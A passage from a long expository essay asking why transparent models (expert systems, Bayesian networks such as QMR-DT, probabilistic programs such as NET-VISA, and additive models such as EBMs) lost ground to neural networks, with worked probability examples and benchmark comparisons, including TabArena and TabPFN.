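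The language models in this comparison are now old. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them. On 70 cases that other researchers had already given to GPT-4, o1-preview was exactly or very nearly right in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4. That gain is about twice DXplain's lead over ChatGPT-4 when laboratory results were included. The related model o1 also did better than two attending physicians on 79 real emergency room cases. At triage, when doctors have the least information, it was right or very close in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. The study appeared in *Science* in 2026 without the word "superhuman" in its title, according to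 the reference in EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*.

Newer models have also worked with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarizes a test of 21 language models with less favorable results. The models were fairly good at final diagnoses but consistently struggled to list the possible ones, which is what DXplain does.

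None of these later studies ran DXplain on the same cases. The newest models probably outperform it, but the 2025 comparison still shows that a transparent system could keep up with GPT-4 at a task that doctors find hard. Even then, the language models were more convenient, since they accepted ordinary text, and broader, since they were not built specifically for medicine.

### Separating transparency from writing by hand

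Expert systems seem to have been abandoned mostly because people had to write their knowledge by hand. MYCIN matched specialists and XCON satisfied DEC, but the work of adding and changing rules limited what both could cover. Readable rules reduced that work. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program for identifying molecules, kept much of its knowledge in ordinary program code, and the MYCIN team had learned from it that this was generally slower and less flexible.

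Learning readable rules from patient records would have been a fairer test of transparency, but the MYCIN team lacked the resources to try. The team also saw that it would be difficult, because when a program chains several rules together and gets the wrong answer, someone has to work out which rule was at fault. The team left that to the experts. Backpropagation solves this problem for neural networks by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, but it doesn't directly apply to if-then rules, which can't be changed by small amounts. Transparency therefore deserves part of the blame, because the form that made the rules readable also kept people writing them by hand.

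## Why Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs lost ground

Bayesian networks fixed two weaknesses of expert systems. They use real probabilities in place of MYCIN's certainty factors, and software can estimate those probabilities by counting cases in a database, so people don't have to write all the knowledge by hand. Neural networks still overtook Bayesian networks in speech, vision and language, so the labor of writing rules can't be the whole reason that readable models lost ground.

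### How a Bayesian network works

The arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from causes to effects. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

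The vertical bar means "given". Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combined states, but if none has more than three parents, the tables need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu and 5% have strep throat, that neither disease affects the chance of the other, and that nothing else at this clinic causes fever. The network has an arrow from each disease to fever, and fever has this table:

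| Flu | Strep | Probability of fever |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 96% |

For a patient with a fever, that leaves three possibilities:

- Flu only: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.0855
- Strep only: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0270
- Both: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.0048

These add up to 0.1173, and flu is present in 0.0903 of that, so the probability of flu is 77%. A throat swab then confirms strep, which rules out "flu only" and lowers the probability of flu to 0.0048 / 0.0318, or 15%. Strep already accounts for the fever, so the fever is no longer much evidence of flu. Statisticians call this explaining away. Rules like MYCIN's handle it badly, because a rule that treats fever as evidence of flu applies just as strongly after the swab, unless someone writes another rule to cancel it.

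The 96% in the table follows from the 60% and the 90% under an assumption called noisy-OR. Each cause that is present gets its own independent chance to produce the effect, so the effect is absent only if every one of them fails:

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the strengths of the causes that are present. For flu and strep together, the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. With ten possible causes, a full table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, while noisy-OR needs ten, or eleven with an allowance for unlisted causes. A doctor can also understand what each number means, such as how often flu alone causes a fever. The assumption fails when causes interact, as when two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together.

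### Pathfinder and QMR-DT

Pathfinder, which researchers began at Stanford in the 1980s, helped pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases from what they saw under the microscope. It covered more than 60 diseases and about 100 findings. One expert spent about 35 hours building the graph and 40 more hours assigning some 14,000 probabilities. That was little work compared with maintaining XCON, which required changing thousands of rules a year.

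In 1992, David Heckerman and Bharat Nathwani reported that Pathfinder's diagnoses were at least as good as those of Nathwani, the expert who had supplied its knowledge. Pathfinder also did better than a version that ignored the dependencies between findings. As with MYCIN, readability did not obviously reduce accuracy.

Pathfinder's calculations were easy partly because it assumed that each patient had exactly one of the diseases. That is reasonable for a lymph node but not for a hospital patient with diabetes, pneumonia and heart disease. QMR-DT, a 1991 network for internal medicine converted from the expert system QMR, allowed a patient to have any combination of its 534 diseases. It linked them to about 4,000 findings with around 40,000 arrows, and its probabilities would have been impossible to fill in without noisy-OR. In early tests, its diagnoses were about as good as QMR's.

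QMR-DT had far too many combinations of diseases to check one by one. The Quickscore algorithm avoids listing them, but the computation doubles with every positive finding. Twenty positive findings require about a million terms, and 40 require about a trillion. So the network was slowest on patients with many symptoms, who are often the ones doctors most need help with.

### Why inference is hard

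In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find out whether some choice of true or false values for the variables satisfies every condition in a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C".

Each letter becomes a variable that is true with probability 0.5. Each condition becomes a variable whose parents are its three letters, and it is true exactly when the condition holds. A chain of further variables leads to a final one that is true only if every condition holds. The probability that this final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly computed exact probabilities in every Bayesian network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

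This result describes the worst case. Exact inference is fast if a network has at most one path between any two variables. Networks with more paths are still manageable if the groups of variables those paths connect are small, but in QMR-DT these groups were large.

The usual solution is to approximate. The simplest method simulates many patients and keeps those who match the evidence. But if only one patient in a million has a given combination of symptoms, 1,000 useful samples take about a billion simulations. Better samplers start from one plausible explanation and change it step by step, but they can get stuck near it without the user noticing. Variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the true one, are faster but often understate the uncertainty. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even guaranteeing a rough answer is NP-hard in general.

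Approximation also reduces transparency. A doctor can check any probability in QMR-DT, but reading the network doesn't show whether a sampler has run long enough. If it hasn't, the diagnosis could be wrong even when every number in the model is right.

The difficulty comes from requiring answers that follow exactly from a stated model, so the readable form is not entirely to blame. A neural network that goes straight from symptoms to diseases takes the same short time for every patient, but its answers are not guaranteed to match any model's probabilities.

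### Speech and the variables nobody could name

Someone building a readable Bayesian network also has to choose its variables. Diseases and symptoms already have names, but most of the useful features of images, raw sound and text don't. Crook and colleagues made this point in their case against Rudin.

Speech recognition lets us separate this problem from the amount of computation that inference requires. Hidden Markov models, which won DARPA's 1970s contest, dominated the field for decades. In a typical system, each hidden state stood for part of a phoneme, one of the basic sounds of a language. Each state had a probability of leading to each other state and a mixture of bell curves describing the sounds it produced. Exact inference took little computation because a standard algorithm finds the most likely sequence of states in time proportional to the length of the recording.

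Around 2010, researchers kept the states but replaced the bell curves with a neural network. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published results that included these error rates on recorded telephone conversations:

| How the system scored sounds | Training speech | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves | 309 hours | 23.6% |
| Bell curves | 2,000 hours | 17.1% |
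| Neural network | 309 hours | 16.1% |

The older method still did worse with more than six times as much data. In 2016, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on the same test, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Later systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, convert sound to text with one network and have no phoneme states.

The neural network learned acoustic patterns that tell a "b" from a "p" in a stranger's voice on a bad line. Linguists had names for the sounds of English but not for these patterns. The bell curves had not been very readable either, since a system could contain many thousands of them. The hidden Markov model lost even though its inference was fast, which counts against the prediction, drawn earlier from Sutton's argument, that these models would lose where inference gained little from cheaper computation.

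People can also avoid the naming problem by letting software create the variables, but the resulting Bayesian network can be opaque. The deep belief networks that helped revive neural networks in 2006 are an example. Their lower layers are formally a Bayesian network with hundreds of hidden variables. Nobody chose what those variables should mean, and most had no obvious meaning after training.

### Probabilistic programs

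A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, but a probabilistic program can create variables as it runs, so it can describe a world with an unknown number of things. The program below, simplified from a model in Stuart Russell's lecture slides *The Future of AI*, describes a worldwide network of earthquake sensors. The symbol ~ means "is a random draw from", and the text after each # is a comment.

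```
number of events ~ Poisson(4.6 × hours)       # about 4.6 per hour, worldwide
for each event e:
    time(e)      ~ Uniform(0, hours)          # equally likely at any moment
    place(e)     ~ PastEvents or Anywhere     # 99.9% near past events, 0.1% anywhere
    magnitude(e) ~ 2 + Exponential(ln 10)     # one unit stronger = ten times rarer
    for each station s:
        heard(e, s) ~ Chance(magnitude(e), distance(e, s))
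        if heard(e, s):
            arrival(e, s) = time(e) + TravelTime(distance(e, s)) + error
for each station s:
    false alarms(s) ~ Poisson(rate(s) × hours)  # noise that looks like a signal
```

The program simulates a day of earthquakes and the signals they would cause when it is run forwards. As with Russell's account-fraud program, inference runs it backwards, from the signals that stations recorded to the events that best explain them. People write the structure, but software can learn many of the numbers from past data, such as each station's sensitivity.

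The languages for writing such programs differ mainly in how much of the inference they handle for the user.

| Language | Year | What it made automatic |
|---|---|---|
| BUGS | 1989 | Building a sampler from a description of the model |
| BLOG | 2005 | Reasoning about an unknown number of objects |
| Church | 2008 | Inference for any program that makes random choices |
| Stan | 2012 | Tuning a fast sampler that follows the slope of the probability |
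| Pyro | 2017 | Approximate inference with the help of neural networks |
| Gen | 2019 | Much of the mathematics behind samplers that users customize |

The probabilistic programming languages Stan and Church make different trade-offs between speed and generality. Stan is fast and popular with scientists, but it can't directly handle models in which the number of objects, such as earthquakes, is unknown. Church accepts almost any program, but its general-purpose inference methods are often too slow to be useful.

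### NET-VISA and the nuclear test ban

The fullest practical test of the approach comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing to enforce a treaty that is not yet in force. Its computers in Vienna combine signals from sensors around the world into a list of events, which analysts then correct. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) explains that this is difficult because the sensors report thousands of detections a day, and as many as 90% of them are false. The organization's existing program, Global Association, missed nearly a third of the events in the range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were not real.

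NET-VISA is a fuller version of the program above, covering about 120 seismic stations and 14 kinds of seismic wave. Unlike the usual methods, it counts the lack of a detection as evidence, so a supposed explosion becomes less likely if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing.

On seven days of data that Arora and colleagues held out from training, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association without reporting more false ones. It also found events that the analysts had missed but regional networks confirmed. The gain has lasted in daily use. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association. Just over half of the events on either list did not appear in the bulletin.

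NET-VISA assigns a low probability to events in places with few past earthquakes, which raised the worry that it might miss a nuclear test there. The model's transparency helped with this worry, because its score for an event is a sum of separate terms and people can inspect the one for location. For North Korea's 2013 test, the location term lowered the score by only 12.7 points, and the total was 821.5.

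Still, adoption has been slow. Researchers started the project in 2009, and analysts began using NET-VISA in 2018 only as a supplement, after reviewing Global Association's list. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) reports that some of NET-VISA's events broke the organization's official criteria for an event, and that enforcing the criteria lowered its performance by 5%. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei et al., 2025) reports that experts also worried that errors in its weekly retraining could disrupt operations. The developers tried training it on about ten years of data instead, which raised its agreement with the analysts from 77% to 78% of their events.

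Russell's slides prematurely call NET-VISA the operational system. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that a working group of member states approved it in 2025 as the new starting point for analysts, but this approval only permitted the switch. A readable program that clearly outperformed its rival took about 16 years to get that far, so slow adoption is not always a sign of weak performance.

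NET-VISA is weaker evidence that inference can be automated, because its developers wrote the search by hand, even though the model fits on a slide. The search proposes events that would explain single detections, moves detections from one event to another, tries nearby locations and magnitudes, and deletes events that score badly. *Seismic 2-D* (Arora and Russell, 2017) later presented a much simpler version of the problem, on a perfectly spherical Earth, as a challenge for designers of probabilistic programming languages.

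Also, the program that NET-VISA beat was hand-tuned and dated from the 1990s. NET-VISA's record shows that a readable model can be the best tool in use, but not how well a neural network trained on the same detections would do.

NET-VISA's input has meaningful parts because other software has already turned the raw vibrations into a list of arrivals. A successor, SIGVISA, skips that step. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes how SIGVISA models the raw waveforms while keeping named variables for quantities such as each wave's arrival time and strength. A readable model can therefore handle raw signals if the physics behind them is known.

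### Handwriting from a single example

The other well-known test compared a probabilistic program directly with neural networks. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used Omniglot, the authors' collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A person or program saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

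Their system represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program chooses the number of strokes, builds each one from simple pen movements, and sets where it starts relative to the others. To produce a particular example, it adds some wobble to the pen, stretches or tilts the result, and puts ink on the page. Given a new image, the system searches for programs that could have drawn it, then checks how well each program could also have drawn each of the 20 candidates.

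People had an error rate of 4.5%, and the system had one of 3.3%. A standard neural network for images had an error rate of 13.5%, and one designed for the task had 8.0%. When Lake and colleagues removed the system's ability to build characters out of several parts, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

It could also do things that the image classifiers couldn't, such as draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only three of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance.

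Four years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed neural networks' progress. Many researchers had switched to an easier task, telling apart characters from different alphabets, and had enlarged the training set with rotated copies. The prototypical network, a popular design, had an error rate of 4.0% on that task but 13.7% on the original, in which the characters come from the same alphabet. Another network reached 1.5% on the original task when its training set included rotated and distorted images. There had been less progress on the drawing tasks, and no new system had attempted all five original tasks.

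*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) then introduced a network that compares two images part by part. Without extra images, it made fewer errors than the 2015 program. It made no errors when it matched all 20 test images to the 20 candidates together, with each image assigned to a different candidate. The table shows how much the result depends on training data.

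| System | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic program (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Prototypical network, retested in 2019 | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| The same network, plus rotated copies | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| The same, matching all images together | 0.5% | 1.5% |

With only five alphabets, the network made five times as many errors as the program. The two were nearly level once the network's developers added the rotated copies. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) treats the classification task as largely solved because recent methods do almost perfectly on it.

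The program needed less data than the neural networks because Lake and colleagues built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes and trained it on recordings of people drawing. The neural networks learned from images alone. Strokes are the right intermediate variable for handwriting, and everyone knows the word for them, but nobody has an equally good list of intermediate variables for photographs.

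### Faster inference in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made inference much faster. Samplers used to run poorly on graphics processors because each step depends on the one before. Users could run many samplers side by side, but this didn't make any one of them faster. In 2025, David Zoltowski and colleagues at Stanford treated the sequence of steps as one large system of equations, guessed all the steps at once and corrected the guesses in parallel. In some of their examples, tens of these corrections replaced hundreds of thousands of steps.

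Programmers also no longer need to write special code for the processors. GenJAX, a relative of Gen that McCoy Becker and colleagues presented in January 2026, automatically converts both a probabilistic program and its inference method to run on many values at once. They found it about as fast as code that experts had optimized by hand. This partly addresses Hooker's objection that readable models lost partly because the available chips didn't suit them. Cooper's theorem still applies, so inference will remain impractical for some networks.

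Hybrids go further and use a neural network for the inference. When two neutron stars collide, astronomers want to know quickly where to point their telescopes, but a full analysis of the gravitational waves can take hours or longer. Maximilian Dax and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that they had cut this to about one second. They simulated many collisions with a physical model whose variables include the two masses, the distance and the position in the sky, then trained a network to estimate these variables from the signal.

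Nobody can read that network, but its answers are easier to trust than a typical network's because the physical model can score each one by how well it explains the signal, and poor answers get less weight. Proof-carrying code similarly separates producing a result from checking it. Russell's plan for well-founded AI would also benefit, since one of its requirements is inference that takes little compute.

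Other hybrids put the neural network inside the model. Reuben Feinman and Lake, for instance, kept the sequence of pen strokes from the 2015 character program but used neural networks to predict the next stroke. This makes the model more flexible, and it also means that a reader can see which strokes the model selected but not why it assigned them a high probability.

### Which obstacle mattered most

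The need to name variables best explains where these models succeeded or failed. Inference speed explains less, since hidden Markov models lost despite fast inference, and NET-VISA and the character program did well despite needing heavy computation to search. For those two programs, people already knew which variables to name, from seismology and from the way a pen moves. The same is true in many fields where scientists still rely on Stan and similar tools, often because they want to know the value of a named quantity, such as a drug's effect, more than they want a prediction.

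The second reason is the amount of computation that inference requires. This seriously hampered QMR-DT and probably kept people from trying larger models, though no one knows how many of those would have succeeded.

Transparency is still partly to blame for the lost ground, because Lipton's decomposability requires meaningful variables. Requiring transparency does little harm when people can name the variables a model needs. Otherwise, they can either leave those variables out and lose accuracy, or let the software invent them and lose the ability to read the model. Rudin's condition that inputs be meaningful implies nearly the same limit, although SIGVISA suggests that meaningful causes can sometimes make up for meaningless inputs. The limit could also shift if language models turn out to be good at proposing variables and writing the programs.

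The evidence for this ranking is a handful of cases that differ in many ways. A controlled test would train three systems on one perceptual task, such as speech recognition, using the same recordings and the same amount of computation: a probabilistic program with named variables, a program of the same form whose variables are learned and unnamed, and an ordinary neural network. Both programs could use a neural network for inference, so that a slow sampler wouldn't hold either of them back.

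If the nameless program kept up with the ordinary network and the named one didn't, naming would be the obstacle. If the named program caught up when given more computation for inference, the obstacle would be the amount of computation inference needs, and cheaper hardware might bring these models back. If both programs stayed behind however much computation they had, the problem would be the form of the model, and better names wouldn't help.

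## How additive models compare with opaque ones on tabular data

Every column in tabular data already has a name, which avoids the problem that hurt Bayesian networks most. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is therefore strongest here, and generalized additive models (GAMs) are a good test of it. GAMs are often nearly as accurate as opaque models, but they usually score below them on TabArena, the main current benchmark.

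### One curve per input

A GAM predicts an outcome y from inputs x₁ to xₚ like this:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve learned from data. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where the effects can be added. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

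Hastie and Tibshirani's method learns the curves by repeated smoothing. Suppose a GAM predicts nights in hospital from age and temperature. Both curves start flat. The algorithm subtracts the temperature curve's contribution from each patient's stay, then gets a new age curve by smoothing what is left against age, for instance by averaging it across patients of similar ages. It then updates the temperature curve the same way, and alternates between the two until they stop changing.

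Newer GAMs use boosted trees instead. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. In ordinary boosted models, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, one tree can split on several inputs, so no input has a curve of its own. In the additive version, each tree can split on only one input. Adding up all the trees that split on age gives the age curve, which can include sudden jumps that smoothing would blur.

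People also need to know how far to trust a curve. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that this normally requires refitting the model many times on resampled data, and they propose a method that needs less computation.

### What an additive model cannot express

Suppose that two drugs, A and B, are harmful only in combination, and that equal numbers of patients take neither drug, only A, only B, or both. The last column shows the additive model with the smallest squared error.

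| Drugs taken | Actual nights in hospital | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| A only | 2 | 3 |
| B only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 5 |

An additive model has to give drug A the same effect whether or not the patient takes drug B. It estimates two extra nights for each drug, so its prediction is off by one night for every patient, including those who take neither drug.

The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as heat maps. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, call the result a GA2M. Their algorithm first fits the best model with one curve per input, then ranks every pair of inputs by how much of the remaining error the pair explains and keeps the top few. One pairwise term would fix the example above. But if the harm required three drugs, with 10 nights for patients on all three and 2 for everyone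 else, the best model with pairwise terms would again be wrong by one night for every patient.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is the best-known model of this kind. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the common claim that EBMs are about as accurate as XGBoost while remaining completely interpretable.

### The pneumonia model that made asthma look protective

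In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk) of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have deprived them of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

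The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix that one error, such as removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what other errors needed fixing. They therefore rejected the networks and chose logistic regression.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used another of the project's datasets, with 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. They also trained models on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs for each, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

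| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data. The best additive model beat it by 0.014, so the networks may have been slightly more accurate.

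Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from learning its own curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges by hand for the logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. This fits Sutton's view that learning works better than building in human knowledge, although both models here were readable.

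The additive model learned the asthma pattern too. But asthma had its own graph, one of 56 in the model, and the graph showed a negative score. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall.

The graphs also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. In his 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the old networks had probably learned similar errors about chest pain and heart disease. No one knew at the time because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about them.

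Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a low predicted risk was correct for them. Removing the asthma term should make the model look slightly less accurate on such data. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

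Someone could have found the asthma problem in a network by switching the asthma input on and off and watching the predicted risk, but they would have had to repeat this for all 46 inputs and for many patients. Repairs would also be less certain, because a network retrained without the asthma column might partly infer asthma from wheezing, another input.

Readable graphs only help if someone recognizes that a curve is wrong. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the terms that most affected the predictions for particular patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

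### EBMs on TabArena

These case studies are by people who helped develop the method. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test. It compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks. One of the researchers had helped develop RealMLP, a neural network in the comparison. None of them had developed EBMs, though they had help from Paul Koch, who worked on the 2015 pneumonia study.

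TabArena rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess, with a random forest at its default settings fixed at 1,000.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and combined | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
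| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 | 14.9% |

With default settings, the EBM was level with LightGBM and close to XGBoost, which may be why so many people report that EBMs are just as accurate. Tuning and combining several versions raised LightGBM's rating by 326 points but the EBM's by only 90. The resulting 240-point gap means LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80% of the time.

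The tuning was fair to EBMs. Every model in the table got its default settings plus 200 random ones, and the EBM's developers chose the range for its random settings. Erickson and colleagues failed to enforce their one-hour limit on EBM training runs, which helped the EBM slightly. The EBM's best rating is also generous because it comes from a weighted mix of EBMs, which is harder to interpret than a single one.

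Other comparisons have been less fair. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) tested EBMs on 55 datasets but turned off their pairwise terms to save computation, which may understate their accuracy.

Elo doesn't measure how large a win is. The last column of the table does this better, because it shows how much lower the best model's error on each dataset was than the listed model's, on average. If the best model for a task had an AUC of 0.850, and so an error of 0.150, a model with the EBM's average gap would have an AUC of about 0.825, and one with LightGBM's would have about 0.836. Many hospitals might accept the loss of about 0.01 from using an EBM instead of LightGBM in return for being able to find an error like the asthma one. However, the percentages can exaggerate the gap when a dataset is nearly solved and the remaining errors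 are tiny.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official leaderboard as of June 10, 2026. The EBM had an Elo rating of 1,272 and LightGBM had 1,433, a gap of 161 points. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that EBMs are catching up. Linear models were at 962, which puts the EBM about two-thirds of the way from their rating to LightGBM's.

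### How the gap depends on dataset size

In theory, additive models should do best on small tables. Fang and colleagues prove that if the true relationship is additive and its curves are not too steep, the squared error of their EBM variant shrinks in proportion to p × n^(−2/3), for p inputs and n rows. Having eight times as many rows therefore cuts the error to a quarter. Adding inputs raises the error relatively little, because the model does not have to learn how they all combine.

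More data don't remove the error caused by missing interactions. In the drug example, the additive model would still be wrong by one night after training on a million patients. An opaque model can use the extra data to learn the interaction, so its advantage should grow wherever complicated interactions matter.

The hospital results fit this only weakly. The GA2M beat boosted trees by 0.008 on the pneumonia data and tied them on the readmission data, which had about 20 times as many training patients. The tie counts against the prediction, drawn earlier from Sutton and Breiman, that additive models fall behind as tables grow. But two datasets that differ in so many ways can't settle the question, and boosted trees have improved since 2015.

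### Pretrained tabular models

The top models on TabArena are now pretrained neural networks, also called tabular foundation models. The best known is TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022 and now comes from the company Prior Labs. Its developers train it on huge numbers of artificial tables, which they generate from random networks of cause and effect. For each table, TabPFN is given some rows with their answers and learns to predict the answers for the rest.

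A user then gives the trained network a real table, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, along with some new applicants. The network processes all the rows together and predicts whether each applicant will repay, without changing its parameters. It infers the task from the examples, much as a language model does from examples in its prompt.

The first version of TabPFN handled only 1,000 rows of clean numbers. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), later versions raised the limit to 10,000 rows, then 100,000 and, in May 2026, a million. On the June leaderboard, TabPFN-3 had an Elo rating of 1,673 without tuning. This was 401 points above the tuned EBM, so TabPFN-3 should win about 91% of comparisons between the two.

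Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports another large improvement. The model has a rating of 1,866, compared with 1,474 for RealMLP and 1,404 for LightGBM. The results don't include EBMs, but if EBMs are still about 160 points below LightGBM, TabPFN-3.5 should beat them about 97% of the time.

Its lead over LightGBM is 424 points on the 36 smaller datasets, which have up to 10,000 training rows, and 721 points on the 15 larger ones. Earlier pretrained models, by contrast, had done best on small tables.

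TabPFN's improvements over boosted trees are modest in absolute terms but consistent. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN over 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults and on 6 of 7 about the size of the loss.

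Pretrained models have been weaker on very large tables and on data from new sources. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them with eight conventional models on 142 datasets. The pretrained models did very well on small tables but lost to tuned trees and neural networks on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also lost on grouped data, where the test rows come from a source absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed both gaps and matches the best conventional models on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows.

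The grouped tests matter for the asthma problem. TabArena splits each table at random, so a model can score better by learning how particular hospitals treated their patients. It would score worse on new hospitals that treated asthma differently. *Beyond IID* did not include EBMs, so it doesn't show whether they would do any better.

TabPFN would probably learn the asthma pattern from the pneumonia data. Post-hoc methods, which Prior Labs has made much faster, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction and might reveal the pattern. But they would not let a doctor edit it, because TabPFN has no asthma curve to delete.

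### Who still uses additive models

Additive models are still common where people want to see the curves or have to justify individual predictions. A traditional credit scorecard is an additive model, because it assigns points to each range of each input and adds them up. Insurers use GAMs and similar models to set prices. Epidemiologists use them to estimate, for example, how deaths rise with air pollution after allowing for season and temperature, and ecologists use them to study where species live. The French electricity company EDF has long used them to forecast demand. Microsoft's free InterpretML software includes EBMs.

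For many of these users, a more accurate opaque model would not replace an additive one. An epidemiologist who wants the pollution curve can't get it from a list of predicted deaths. Lenders and insurers care more about the predictions, so they have more reason to switch.

### Whether the older pattern is repeating

Pretrained models became more accurate on tabular data as their developers enlarged the networks and trained them on more varied artificial tables, without adding facts about medicine or credit. They have overtaken methods that had been the standard choice for years. This partly repeats what happened in chess and speech, and it is what Sutton would expect from a general method that uses a lot of computation.

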